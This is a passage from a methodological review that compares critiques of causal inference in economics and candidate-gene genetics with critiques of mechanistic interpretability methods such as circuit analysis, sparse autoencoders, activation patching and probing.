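LaLonde then put the randomised control group aside and did what an economist would have done without one. He compared the participants with people from a national survey and adjusted for differences between them, using several survey groups and standard adjustments. The table shows some of the estimated effects on annual earnings.

| Comparison group | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference in earnings growth | Adjusted for all available variables |
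|---|---|---|---|
| Women: randomised controls | $861 | $833 | $854 |
| Women: household heads | −$2,143 | $3,097 | $1,664 |
| Women: on welfare and not working | $2,915 | $3,145 | $2,919 |
| Men: randomised controls | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| Men: household heads | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |

With the randomised controls, the choice of method hardly mattered. With the survey groups, it could turn a large benefit into a large loss.

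The growth column shows how one of these errors arose. Between 1975 and 1979, the participating women's annual earnings rose by $3,775 and the randomised controls' by $2,942, a difference of $833. The female household heads' earnings rose by only $713, so subtracting that figure instead makes the programme look more than three times as effective. Women in both randomised groups had applied at a low point in their working lives, and many would have earned more later without any help.

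LaLonde also checked whether an economist could have spotted the bad estimates without the experiment. A fair comparison group should have earned about as much as the participants in 1975, before the programme began. The women on welfare who were not working passed this check, with an adjusted earnings gap of only $100. Yet comparing participants with them gave an estimate about $2,100 too high, perhaps because the participants had all applied for the programme and were keener to work than other women with similar earnings.

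The experimental result for men had a standard error of $476, so the true effect could have been zero. But that uncertainty is far too small to explain an estimate of −$8,067.

Imbens and Xu (2025) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* how LaLonde's data later became a standard test for new methods. In the 1990s, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba found a tape reader that could still read the files. They compared participants only with people who had a similar estimated chance of joining the programme, and came close to the experimental result. But they used only the 62% of LaLonde's male participants who had earnings records for 1974.

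Imbens and Xu tried a range of modern methods and found that this success was unusual. With comparison men from one survey, most methods came close to the experimental answer. With men from another, removing those who were too dissimilar made the estimates agree with one another but did not make them correct. After this removal, the experimental answer was $306, but every modern estimate was negative, although the margins of error were wide. The methods also estimated that the programme had greatly reduced earnings in 1975, before it began.

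### Designs that name their source of variation

Many economists turned to situations in which chance, or something close to it, decides who receives a treatment. They use the term "identification strategy" for the reason a comparison can be treated as fair. In a randomised experiment, researchers create the chance variation themselves, while in the other common strategies they find it in existing lotteries, rules and events.

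An instrumental variable changes who receives a treatment but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Suppose a college awards scholarships by lottery. Of every 100 applicants, 60 would attend anyway, 30 would stay away even if they won, and 10 would attend only if they won. If winners later earn $500 a year more than losers on average, and the lottery affects earnings only through attendance, the whole difference must come from those 10. Attending therefore raised their earnings by an average of $500/0.10, or $5,000 a year. The assumption would fail if the money also helped some of the 60 who would have attended anyway, by letting them study instead of taking a job.

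Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff. If a college gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 70 on an exam, students who score 69 and 70 should be almost alike except for the scholarship. This would no longer hold if examiners raised their favourite students' scores to reach the cutoff.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group, and assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. LaLonde's growth column used this method, and the assumption was false for the household heads. Economists now usually check the assumption by plotting both groups over several years. *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics* (Currie, Kleven and Zwiers, 2019) reports that economists rarely use the method without such a graph. LaLonde had only one year of earnings from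 before the programme, too little to show a trend.

The data cannot fully prove any of these assumptions, but each is a specific statement about a lottery, a cutoff or two groups, so someone who knows the setting can dispute it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu propose that interpretability researchers also state their identification assumptions.

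### How many economists adopted them

Currie and colleagues searched the full text of 10,324 working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research in applied microeconomics, the study of people, firms and particular markets. Between 1980 and 2018, the share that explicitly mentioned identification rose from about 4% to 50%. By 2018, more than 40% mentioned an experiment or a design that resembles one, and almost a quarter mentioned difference-in-differences, which hardly any had mentioned before 1990.

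*Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) gives a newer count: 63% of applied microeconomics papers mentioned such methods in 2024, compared with 47% in finance and 39% in macroeconomics and other fields. This count also includes instrumental variables, so part of the apparent rise from 40% comes from the broader definition.

Because an author can mention a method without using it, Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, used a language model to extract individual claims from 44,852 working papers and record the evidence for each. The average share of a paper's claims that rested on one of these designs rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020. Most claims still rested on other evidence, such as theory or a simple correlation.

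### Selective reporting continued

A researcher with a valid instrument can still try several equations and publish the one that gives a significant result. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2019) looked for this in more than 12,000 statistical tests published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015. If researchers reported results regardless of significance, there should be no unexplained cluster of results just past the usual threshold.

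Brodeur and colleagues found substantial selective reporting in studies that used difference-in-differences and, especially, instrumental variables. They estimated that about 15% of marginally significant claims in instrumental variable papers were misleading. Randomised trials and regression discontinuity studies had much less of it, probably because these methods leave researchers fewer choices. A trial fixes the comparison group in advance, whereas a researcher using instrumental variables may be able to choose among several instruments and many sets of control variables.

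The two designs with the worst record, instrumental variables and difference-in-differences, were also the most popular. In *Data Types and Empirical Methods in 27 Top Economics Journals*, Feng, Wang and Zhou (2026) classified 3,125 empirical papers from 2014 to 2018 by hand. Among studies of individual people, firms or similar units, instrumental variables accounted for nearly half and difference-in-differences for about a quarter. Economists had made progress in telling rival causal explanations apart, but much less in ending the habit of fitting many equations and publishing a favourite.

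Economists have also found faults in the new designs. One popular regression for comparing groups over time can give the wrong answer when a treatment affects some groups more than others. Feng and colleagues cite a finding that 26 of the 100 most-cited papers published in the *American Economic Review* from 2015 to 2019 used it.

### Did the questions become narrower?

Angus Deaton, James Heckman and other economists objected that researchers were choosing questions to suit the available designs. In the lottery example, the $5,000 estimate applies only to the 10 applicants in 100 whose decision depended on winning. The effect might be quite different for the other 90. The estimate also doesn't predict what would happen if the government doubled the number of college places, since the extra graduates could lower everyone's wages. Deaton argued in 2010 that researchers who start with an instrument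 end up estimating whatever effect it reveals, which may not be the one a policymaker needs.

Heckman preferred to start with an explicit economic model. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), he counts the definition of causal quantities for people constrained by resources and markets among the main achievements of twentieth-century econometrics. A model of how students, colleges and employers respond to one another could predict the effect of an untried policy. But it needs many more assumptions than a lottery-based study does, and those assumptions can be harder to check.

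Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke defended the designs in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), arguing that any estimate comes from a particular time and place, and that general knowledge comes from accumulating many credible estimates. They also pointed out that economists had used the designs to study large questions, such as the causes of economic growth.

Currie and colleagues found that economists increasingly discussed whether their results would hold elsewhere. The share of NBER papers that discussed mechanisms (how an effect comes about) rose from about 20% to 60%. Mentions of explicit models fell in labour economics but rose in public economics and in the study of industries, so economists had not abandoned them.

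The critics' concern about incentives still looks reasonable. Garg and Fetzer found that papers proposing new causal links were more likely to appear in the top five journals when an accepted design supported those links. Without such a design, new links brought little benefit or were associated with worse outcomes. An ambitious economist therefore has a reason to avoid important questions that no lottery or cutoff can answer. We can't tell from counts of published papers how many questions economists have dropped for this reason.

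### From candidate genes to the whole genome

In the 1990s, geneticists studying common conditions such as depression often began with a candidate gene, one whose known biology made it a plausible cause. The serotonin transporter gene was a popular choice because many antidepressants act on the protein it encodes. Researchers typically compared the gene in a few hundred people with and without depression, and accepted a difference at p < 0.05.

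These findings rarely held up. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed 166 reported links between common gene variants and diseases or traits, each studied at least three times, and found that only six had replicated consistently.

The main problem was that most variants have tiny effects. Suppose a variant explains 0.01% of the variation in a trait. A study of 500 people has about a 5.6% chance of detecting it at p < 0.05, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive for a variant with no effect. If 100 of 10,000 tested variants have an effect this size and the rest have none, studies this small will detect about 6 of the 100 and produce about 495 false positives. Researchers could produce even more false positives by testing several definitions of depression or several subgroups and publishing whichever gave a significant result.

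Genome-wide association studies let geneticists search the whole genome for relevant variants instead of guessing which genes mattered. From the mid-2000s, cheap chips could measure hundreds of thousands of variants in each person. The human genome contains roughly a million independent common variants, so the Bonferroni correction gives a significance threshold of 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, which became the field's standard. Journals also came to expect researchers to replicate new findings in separate samples.

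A threshold this strict requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.01% of the variation in a trait, a study would need about 400,000 people. No single laboratory could recruit so many, so geneticists formed consortia and pooled their data. In 2013 a consortium studying depression analysed nearly 19,000 people and found no variant that passed the threshold, but in 2018 Naomi Wray and colleagues analysed about 480,000 and found 44 regions of the genome that did.

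In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues used the new samples, which ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, to test the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression. They found no clear evidence that the variants usually studied in these genes affected depression, either on their own or in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

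Button writes that the genome-wide approach produced many hundreds more reproducible findings than 15 years of small candidate-gene studies. But geneticists had to accept less satisfying answers. Because people inherit neighbouring variants together, a genome-wide study often identifies a region without showing which variant in it matters. For depression, geneticists found many regions that each change the risk very slightly, rather than a single gene.

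### Why factor analysis did not change in the same way

LaLonde could compare an estimate of −$8,067 with an experimental answer of about $800, and Border and colleagues could compare hundreds of small studies with a few huge ones. Psychologists can't check a factor score this way because nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so a psychologist who uses the wrong version of a factor never sees an obviously mistaken result.

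Economists and geneticists could also change their methods and keep studying the same subjects, such as wages or depression. An economist could look for a cutoff, and a geneticist could join a consortium. A psychologist who switched from factors to components had to give up the idea of a hidden cause, and most users of factor analysis had little reason to do that when Varimax gave them neat results automatically.

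Even a field that can check its methods against known answers needs a workable replacement for the criticised methods before it can change. Researchers who study disentangled representations can check their methods against known factors, but they still lack methods that work reliably on real data.

Journals probably helped too. Garg and Fetzer found that economics papers with twice as many claims supported by a causal design were 12% more likely to be published in a top-five journal. This correlation may not be causal, since better economists may both use such designs and write better papers. Genetics had more explicit rules. For example, the journal *Behavior Genetics* announced in 2012 that it would normally expect new candidate-gene findings to have adequate statistical power and a direct replication. By contrast, few psychologists faced any pressure to report how indeterminate their factor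 scores were.

Easier access to data made the new methods practical in economics. From the mid-1990s, the share of NBER papers in applied microeconomics that mention administrative data, such as tax and school records, rose to about 30%. With records on millions of people, an economist can compare only those very close to a cutoff and still have a large sample. Larger samples would not have solved psychologists' problem with factor scores. Brain imaging researchers did not need new data to stop publishing most uncorrected results, because their software already offered corrections.

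### How much credit the critics deserve

The timing is only weak evidence that Leamer and LaLonde changed economics. In the counts by Currie and colleagues, mentions of identification rise almost linearly from 1980, with no obvious jump after Leamer's paper in 1983 or LaLonde's in 1986. Orley Ashenfelter, one of LaLonde's advisers, had already used difference-in-differences in 1978. Leamer's criticism applied to macroeconomics as much as to the study of wages, yet macroeconomists adopted the new designs later and less often. They study whole economies, which seldom have a natural comparison group, so whether suitable designs were available probably mattered at least as much as the criticism.

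Economists took the criticism seriously. Angrist and Pischke present the new methods as an answer to Leamer, though they say his own remedy, sensitivity analysis, was useful but did not transform the field. LaLonde's influence is easier to trace, because researchers have spent decades testing new methods on the data he used. But Imbens and Xu note that several other studies made similar points around the same time, so economists might well have learned the lesson without him.

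In genetics, technology deserves more of the credit. Hirschhorn and colleagues had shown in 2002 how seldom genetic associations replicated, but geneticists could not afford to search the whole genome until a few years later. The critics' influence is clearer in how geneticists used the genotyping chips that made this search possible. They adopted a stricter significance threshold and a replication rule, both designed to prevent the failures the critics had described. Treating each of a million variants as a separate candidate-gene study at p < 0.05 would have produced about 50,000 false positives for each disease. Some researchers kept publishing small candidate-gene studies of depression and other psychiatric conditions for years after the better method was available.

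## Which of these critiques now apply to mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability has uniqueness problems much like those of factor analysis, and one of its popular scores fails the kind of null control that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. But neural networks are far easier to study than minds or brains. Researchers can record every activation, change any part of the network and run it again, so they can count rival explanations and sometimes test them against each other.

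### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logic functions of two inputs. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively for rival explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is on when exactly one input is on.

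An explanation has to specify an algorithm, here a combination of logic gates, and where in the network it runs. Researchers can look for a circuit that produces the right outputs by itself, then work out what its units mean. Or they can propose an algorithm first, then look for units that match its variables under the tests of causal abstraction.

An even smaller network shows why a unit can have more than one meaning. It has two hidden units, and its output is unit 1 minus twice unit 2.

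| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Someone could read a value of unit 1 above 2 as "at least one input is on" and a value of unit 2 above 2 as "both are on". The output is then "at least one, but not both". Someone else could reverse the roles, reading a value of unit 1 above 5 as "both" and any positive value of unit 2 as "at least one". Both readings fit every row of the table.

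An intervention can separate the two readings. If we run the network with neither input on but replace unit 1's value with 6, its value when both are on, the output becomes 6, which is clearly on. The first reading predicts this, because "at least one" is now true and "both" is still false. The second reading wrongly predicts that the output will stay off.

In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Interventions are a stricter test, as the example shows, but they did not identify a single explanation either. Both candidate algorithms that the researchers tried matched the network perfectly under intervention, in 159 different ways altogether.

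As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match under intervention. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. These counts are too low because the search skipped many of the larger circuits and ignored meanings spread over several units when it interpreted circuits.

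Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Méloux and colleagues tested a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem of multiple valid circuits might disappear in large models trained on complex data, but say someone would have to show why.

This is the closest match to the strict identifiability critique, since the field's own criteria can't choose between the explanations. But psychologists using factor analysis had no further access to the factor, whereas interpretability researchers have the whole network and can add stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's activity, including the parts the explanation leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out in these experiments, and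 Méloux and colleagues see little reason to reject a completely different account just because it uses one more unit.

One defence is that several explanations can be true together. A network may contain two circuits that each produce the right answer, so a report that names only one is incomplete but not false. People can also describe the same system correctly at different levels, as when they describe a calculator in terms of arithmetic or transistors. Neither point explains why one circuit should have 536 readings. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying the network, so most of the rivals do conflict.

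A better defence is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and suggest judging explanations by whether they help people predict or control a network. How well this works depends on the purpose. Both readings of the two-unit network predict its normal outputs, but someone who used the second to decide which unit to change would get the wrong result. Finding one sufficient circuit among 85 also doesn't show that a network has no other route to a dangerous behaviour.

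### Aligning any network with any algorithm

In large networks, single units rarely match the variables of an algorithm, so researchers look for each variable in a pattern of activity across many units. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains a reversible map that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, with some of the numbers set aside for each variable. To test the map, researchers run the network on two inputs, swap the numbers for one variable, convert the list back into activations and let the network finish. They then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

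The map is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task.

The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that suitable activations in any layer could produce any possible output. The network also needs enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are.

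Roughly, the proof works because each layer's activations uniquely determine the input that produced them. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that make the rest of the network produce the required output. The alignment is then perfect even though the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

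Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracks the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the person who is not giving. With a flexible map, it aligned perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can.

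Restricting the map to rotations made the results more informative. In the largest model tested, the alignment score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, including the first 3,000 or so steps, before the model had begun to learn the task.

Where a variable seemed to be also depended partly on the kind of map the researchers assumed. A small network was given two pairs of items and had to identify cases where either both pairs matched or neither did. Rotations were much less successful at finding the algorithm's variables in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but nonlinear maps worked about equally well in every layer.

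Rotations are a sensible choice if networks store information along straight lines in the space of activations. Many researchers assume this, but there is evidence that some information is stored in other ways. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a simple map can learn part of the task. Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique answer either, because the XOR network had many perfect alignments although the search used its units directly, without any learned map.

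The theorem resembles the impossibility proof for disentangled representations. In both, unrestricted nonlinear functions allow alternative solutions that a further assumption can rule out. But the alternatives in the earlier proof fit even unlimited data, whereas Sutter and colleagues describe their perfect map as an extreme form of overfitting. A map they tested scored low on sentences with names that were not in its training data.

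This gives defenders of causal abstraction a reasonable reply, since an alignment that holds for new names and new kinds of sentence is much harder to dismiss. The choice of held-out data also matters, because the flexible maps had done well on new sentences containing familiar names. Similarly, a brain imaging result can hold up in new scans of the same people without applying to anyone else.

### Features that change with the random seed

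A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins training with random weights. If it finds the features that a language model uses, those starting weights should not matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed.

An SAE stores its features in no particular order, so the researchers first had to pair the features from two runs, using an algorithm that finds the best overall one-to-one matching. Each feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the reconstructed activity, and they compared the runs on each. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons paired it with the same partner and the matching directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This standard was not especially strict, since it allows an angle of up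 to about 45 degrees.

Two training runs of an SAE with about 131,000 features, on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two runs of a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Adding more runs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

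Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this explanation scored highly on an automatic test. The closest available feature in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer, often non-English, words. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE might never have learned of the country-name feature.

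The result resembles factor rotation in that different sets of directions can describe much the same activity. However, rotated factors fit the data exactly equally well, while Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to training runs that stop at different local optima.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, and found that the stable ones accounted for most of the features' ability to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Although they changed from run to run, together they occupied a reproducible region of the activation space.

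If so, researchers could make claims about the stable features and the shared region without treating every unstable feature as a discovery. They would report only what all the answers that fit have in common. They would lose some detail, since an unstable feature may be the one that seems to describe the behaviour a researcher cares about.

The amount of instability also depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement when the SAE was of an older type, had fewer features or was trained for longer. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of features were shared. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field in 2026, put the usual figure below 50% and reported that frequent, clear features were the most stable. They recommend that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction error. Stability alone can't show that a feature is real, because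 a consistently biased method would give the same wrong answer every time.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also have to choose how many features an SAE should have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough SAE would find a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further.

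One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructed the model's activity better, the added feature contained something it had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature mostly duplicated features the smaller SAE already had. Features that improved reconstruction usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE, so the study used that threshold as a quick test.

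In Lin and Liu's summary of the finding, about a third of the larger SAE's features are absent from the smaller one. The share was higher for the smallest pair of SAEs, trained on GPT-2, where 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features (43%) had no close match among the smaller SAE's 768. One of these unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

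Training larger SAEs fills such gaps, but it can also combine simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination and activate only "blue square". Training rewards SAEs for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations, even though they contain no new information.

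Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second SAE on the features of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The parts resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on the model. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original features.

The closest older case is Thomson's theory of bonds, which replaced one general ability with thousands of small elements. The likeness is limited, because Thomson's model and Spearman's predicted the same correlations, while a larger SAE reconstructs the activity more accurately than a smaller one. The two SAEs are therefore not in the same equivalence class. They are more like maps drawn at different scales, which can show different levels of detail without contradicting each other.

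That makes the defence based on different levels of description stronger here than for the XOR network. A model might represent both Einstein and scientists in general, and a researcher could choose whichever level suits the task. Leask and colleagues recommend this, but the advice is less useful if SAEs do poorly on practical tasks, as several studies have found. Choosing the level by task also means giving up on a complete inventory of features, which someone would need to check that a model has no feature for, say, deceiving its users.

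### Readable features in random networks

SAEs learn too many features for people to inspect them all, so researchers often ask a language model to read passages where a feature is active and write a short explanation. They then test whether a language model can use the explanation to predict where else the feature is active. A high score seems to show that the SAE has found something meaningful.

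In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activity of language models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, explanations of the SAE features scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest.

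This can happen because a random network still represents each word, or piece of a word, by a fixed list of random numbers. Whenever "serendipitous" appears, the same list enters the network and leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. An SAE can pick up that trace, and a language model will correctly explain it as a feature for that word. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the explanations scored close to chance.

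A defender can therefore say that the SAEs correctly found real structure in text, some of which random networks preserve. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and in simple simulations they found that random networks might even make such structure easier to extract. Even then, a high score would not be evidence that the SAE had found something the model learned.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In random models, later features still responded to only one or a few words. The SAEs had learned different things from the two kinds of network, but this difference was not visible in the average explanation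 score.

This null control is modelled on the one for saliency maps, with the structure of the text playing the same role as the outlines in a photograph. The results differed, however. A Guided Backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph hardly changed when the network was randomised, whereas here the features changed and mainly the scores stayed the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a common way of judging SAEs than against SAEs themselves.

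A similar question applies to probes. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues recorded the activity of a language model with random weights as it processed 300 sentences from film reviews. From this activity, a simple probe predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative, even with cross-validation.

The comparison with the dead salmon is imperfect. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, and its false activity disappeared after a standard correction for multiple tests. The random language model received the words of the review, and words such as "awful" remain informative however the network scrambles them. The probe's result may therefore be real, and a stricter threshold would not remove it. The error is to conclude from it that the model has learned to recognise sentiment. A comparison with random networks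 addresses that conclusion directly, and researchers have since turned this comparison into a formal statistical test.

### Effects through a dormant path

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that activation patching can mislead researchers, as probing can. Patching seems safer because researchers change the network and observe the result, but they often patch only one direction in the space of activations, hoping that it represents a single concept. Such a patch can change the output through a dormant path that plays no part in the behaviour under study, according to Quirke's (2026) summary of the problem in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*.

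A network with three units and output 2B + C shows how. Unit A copies a signal from the input, but nothing later in the network uses that copy. Unit B is always 0, although changing it would strongly affect the output. Unit C also copies the signal and passes it to the output.

| Run | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
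| First input, after patching | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally towards A and B. A run's position along this direction is the average of the two units' values, which is 0 for the first input and 5 for the second. Moving the first run to the second run's position sets both A and B to 5, and the output becomes 10, as it would if the signal had been transferred.

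The patch gave the expected output of 10 even though it did not include C, the only unit that normally carries the signal to the output. Patching C alone would also have given 10, so the researcher cannot tell from the size of the effect which direction the network uses. The chosen direction works because it combines A, which varies with the signal but does not affect the output, with B, which can affect the output but normally stays at 0.

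Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024, arguing partly, as Méloux and colleagues recount it, that the explanations found by distributed alignment search are useful because they still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute largely goes away once each side says what it wants an explanation to do.

That seems right for someone who only wants to change the output, since the patch does so reliably in the example. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to monitor the network. On ordinary inputs, the patched direction still tracks the signal through A, but the explanation predicts well only while A and C agree. If an unusual input raised C to 10 and left A at 0, the output would be 10 and the monitor would read 0.

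The closest older problem comes from economics. A scholarship lottery reveals the effect of attending college only if winning affects earnings solely through attendance. Lin and Liu list a similar assumption for activation patching, that the patch does not activate parallel circuits. Interpretability researchers can check this assumption more easily than economists can. They can check whether a given unit is ever active across thousands of ordinary inputs, whereas an economist can't observe every way a scholarship might change someone's life.

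### A test of what attention heads do

Researchers often claim that a particular attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, has a specific job. They may support the claim by showing that removing the head harms performance on one kind of task, that a probe can read the task from the head's activity, and that restoring the activity restores performance. Quirke asked whether heads that pass these tests also pass a harder one. If a head's activity represents "add", putting that activity into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

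The experiments tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. One of the most promising cases was a group of five attention heads in Qwen that seemed important for adding and subtracting times. Removing them made the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely on these problems, but had a much smaller effect on the other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

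Quirke then copied that head's activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This made the answer to the addition prompt about 3.4 times as likely, but a control that copied activity from a prompt asking for the same operation as the target raised that likelihood more, by a factor of about 3.8. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer. The head seemed to carry general information about its prompt, not an instruction to add.

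Quirke reports eight cases, some with single heads and some with groups of heads, that passed the first three tests and depended on activity during the prompt. None passed the fourth test. In some cases the transfer did almost nothing, and in others the controls had an effect similar to the transfer's.

A failed transfer could also mean that the method isn't sensitive enough. To check, Quirke injected a pattern already known to represent a task. The injection raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't state the task, but had no effect when the prompt asked for a different task. In a small artificial model, the method could override an explicit instruction in one of three training runs. The other two runs had not formed a suitable pattern to move. So the method can detect some reusable states, but nobody has shown that it would detect the kind sought in the attention heads.

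The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke concludes that the four kinds of evidence do not always occur together, but does not claim that the models lack a reusable state for addition. Such a state might be spread over many heads or lie in other parts of the network.

The controls resemble those that Campbell and Fiske recommended to psychologists, which can show that a written test of spatial ability mostly measures skill at written tests. Here, the control prompts showed that an apparent transfer of "add" was mostly a transfer of context. The comparison is weaker as an argument against the heads' usefulness, because a head can be essential to addition in its own prompt without holding anything that works in another. The head needs to pass the transfer test only if a researcher claims that it stores the operation, not just that it matters in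 its own prompt.

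## Which remedies have been tried on interpretability, and how well do they work?

Interpretability researchers have borrowed remedies from most of the older fields. They run null controls, test their methods on networks whose workings they already know, look for assumptions that leave only one possible answer, and propose rules for reporting and reviewing claims. The null controls and the tests on known networks have produced the most evidence so far. Much of it concerns the field's own scores, which often fail to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

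### Random labels

A probe may predict a property accurately because the network represents that property, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to distinguish the two. Their probes read the activity of the language model ELMo and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a fixed random label from the same 45, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. No grammatical rule connects these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

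| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real grammar. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on nonsense, so its 97.3% accuracy on real grammar is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced the memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on real grammar.

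Selectivity also depends on the network, which makes it harder to interpret. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but much less selective there, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe.

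Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, so they had detected more than position.

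### Random networks

The hypothesis test that Méloux and colleagues propose in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomises the network instead of the labels. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network and for B copies with random weights. If b of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, a trained network that beats them all gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches it, p rises to 0.095.

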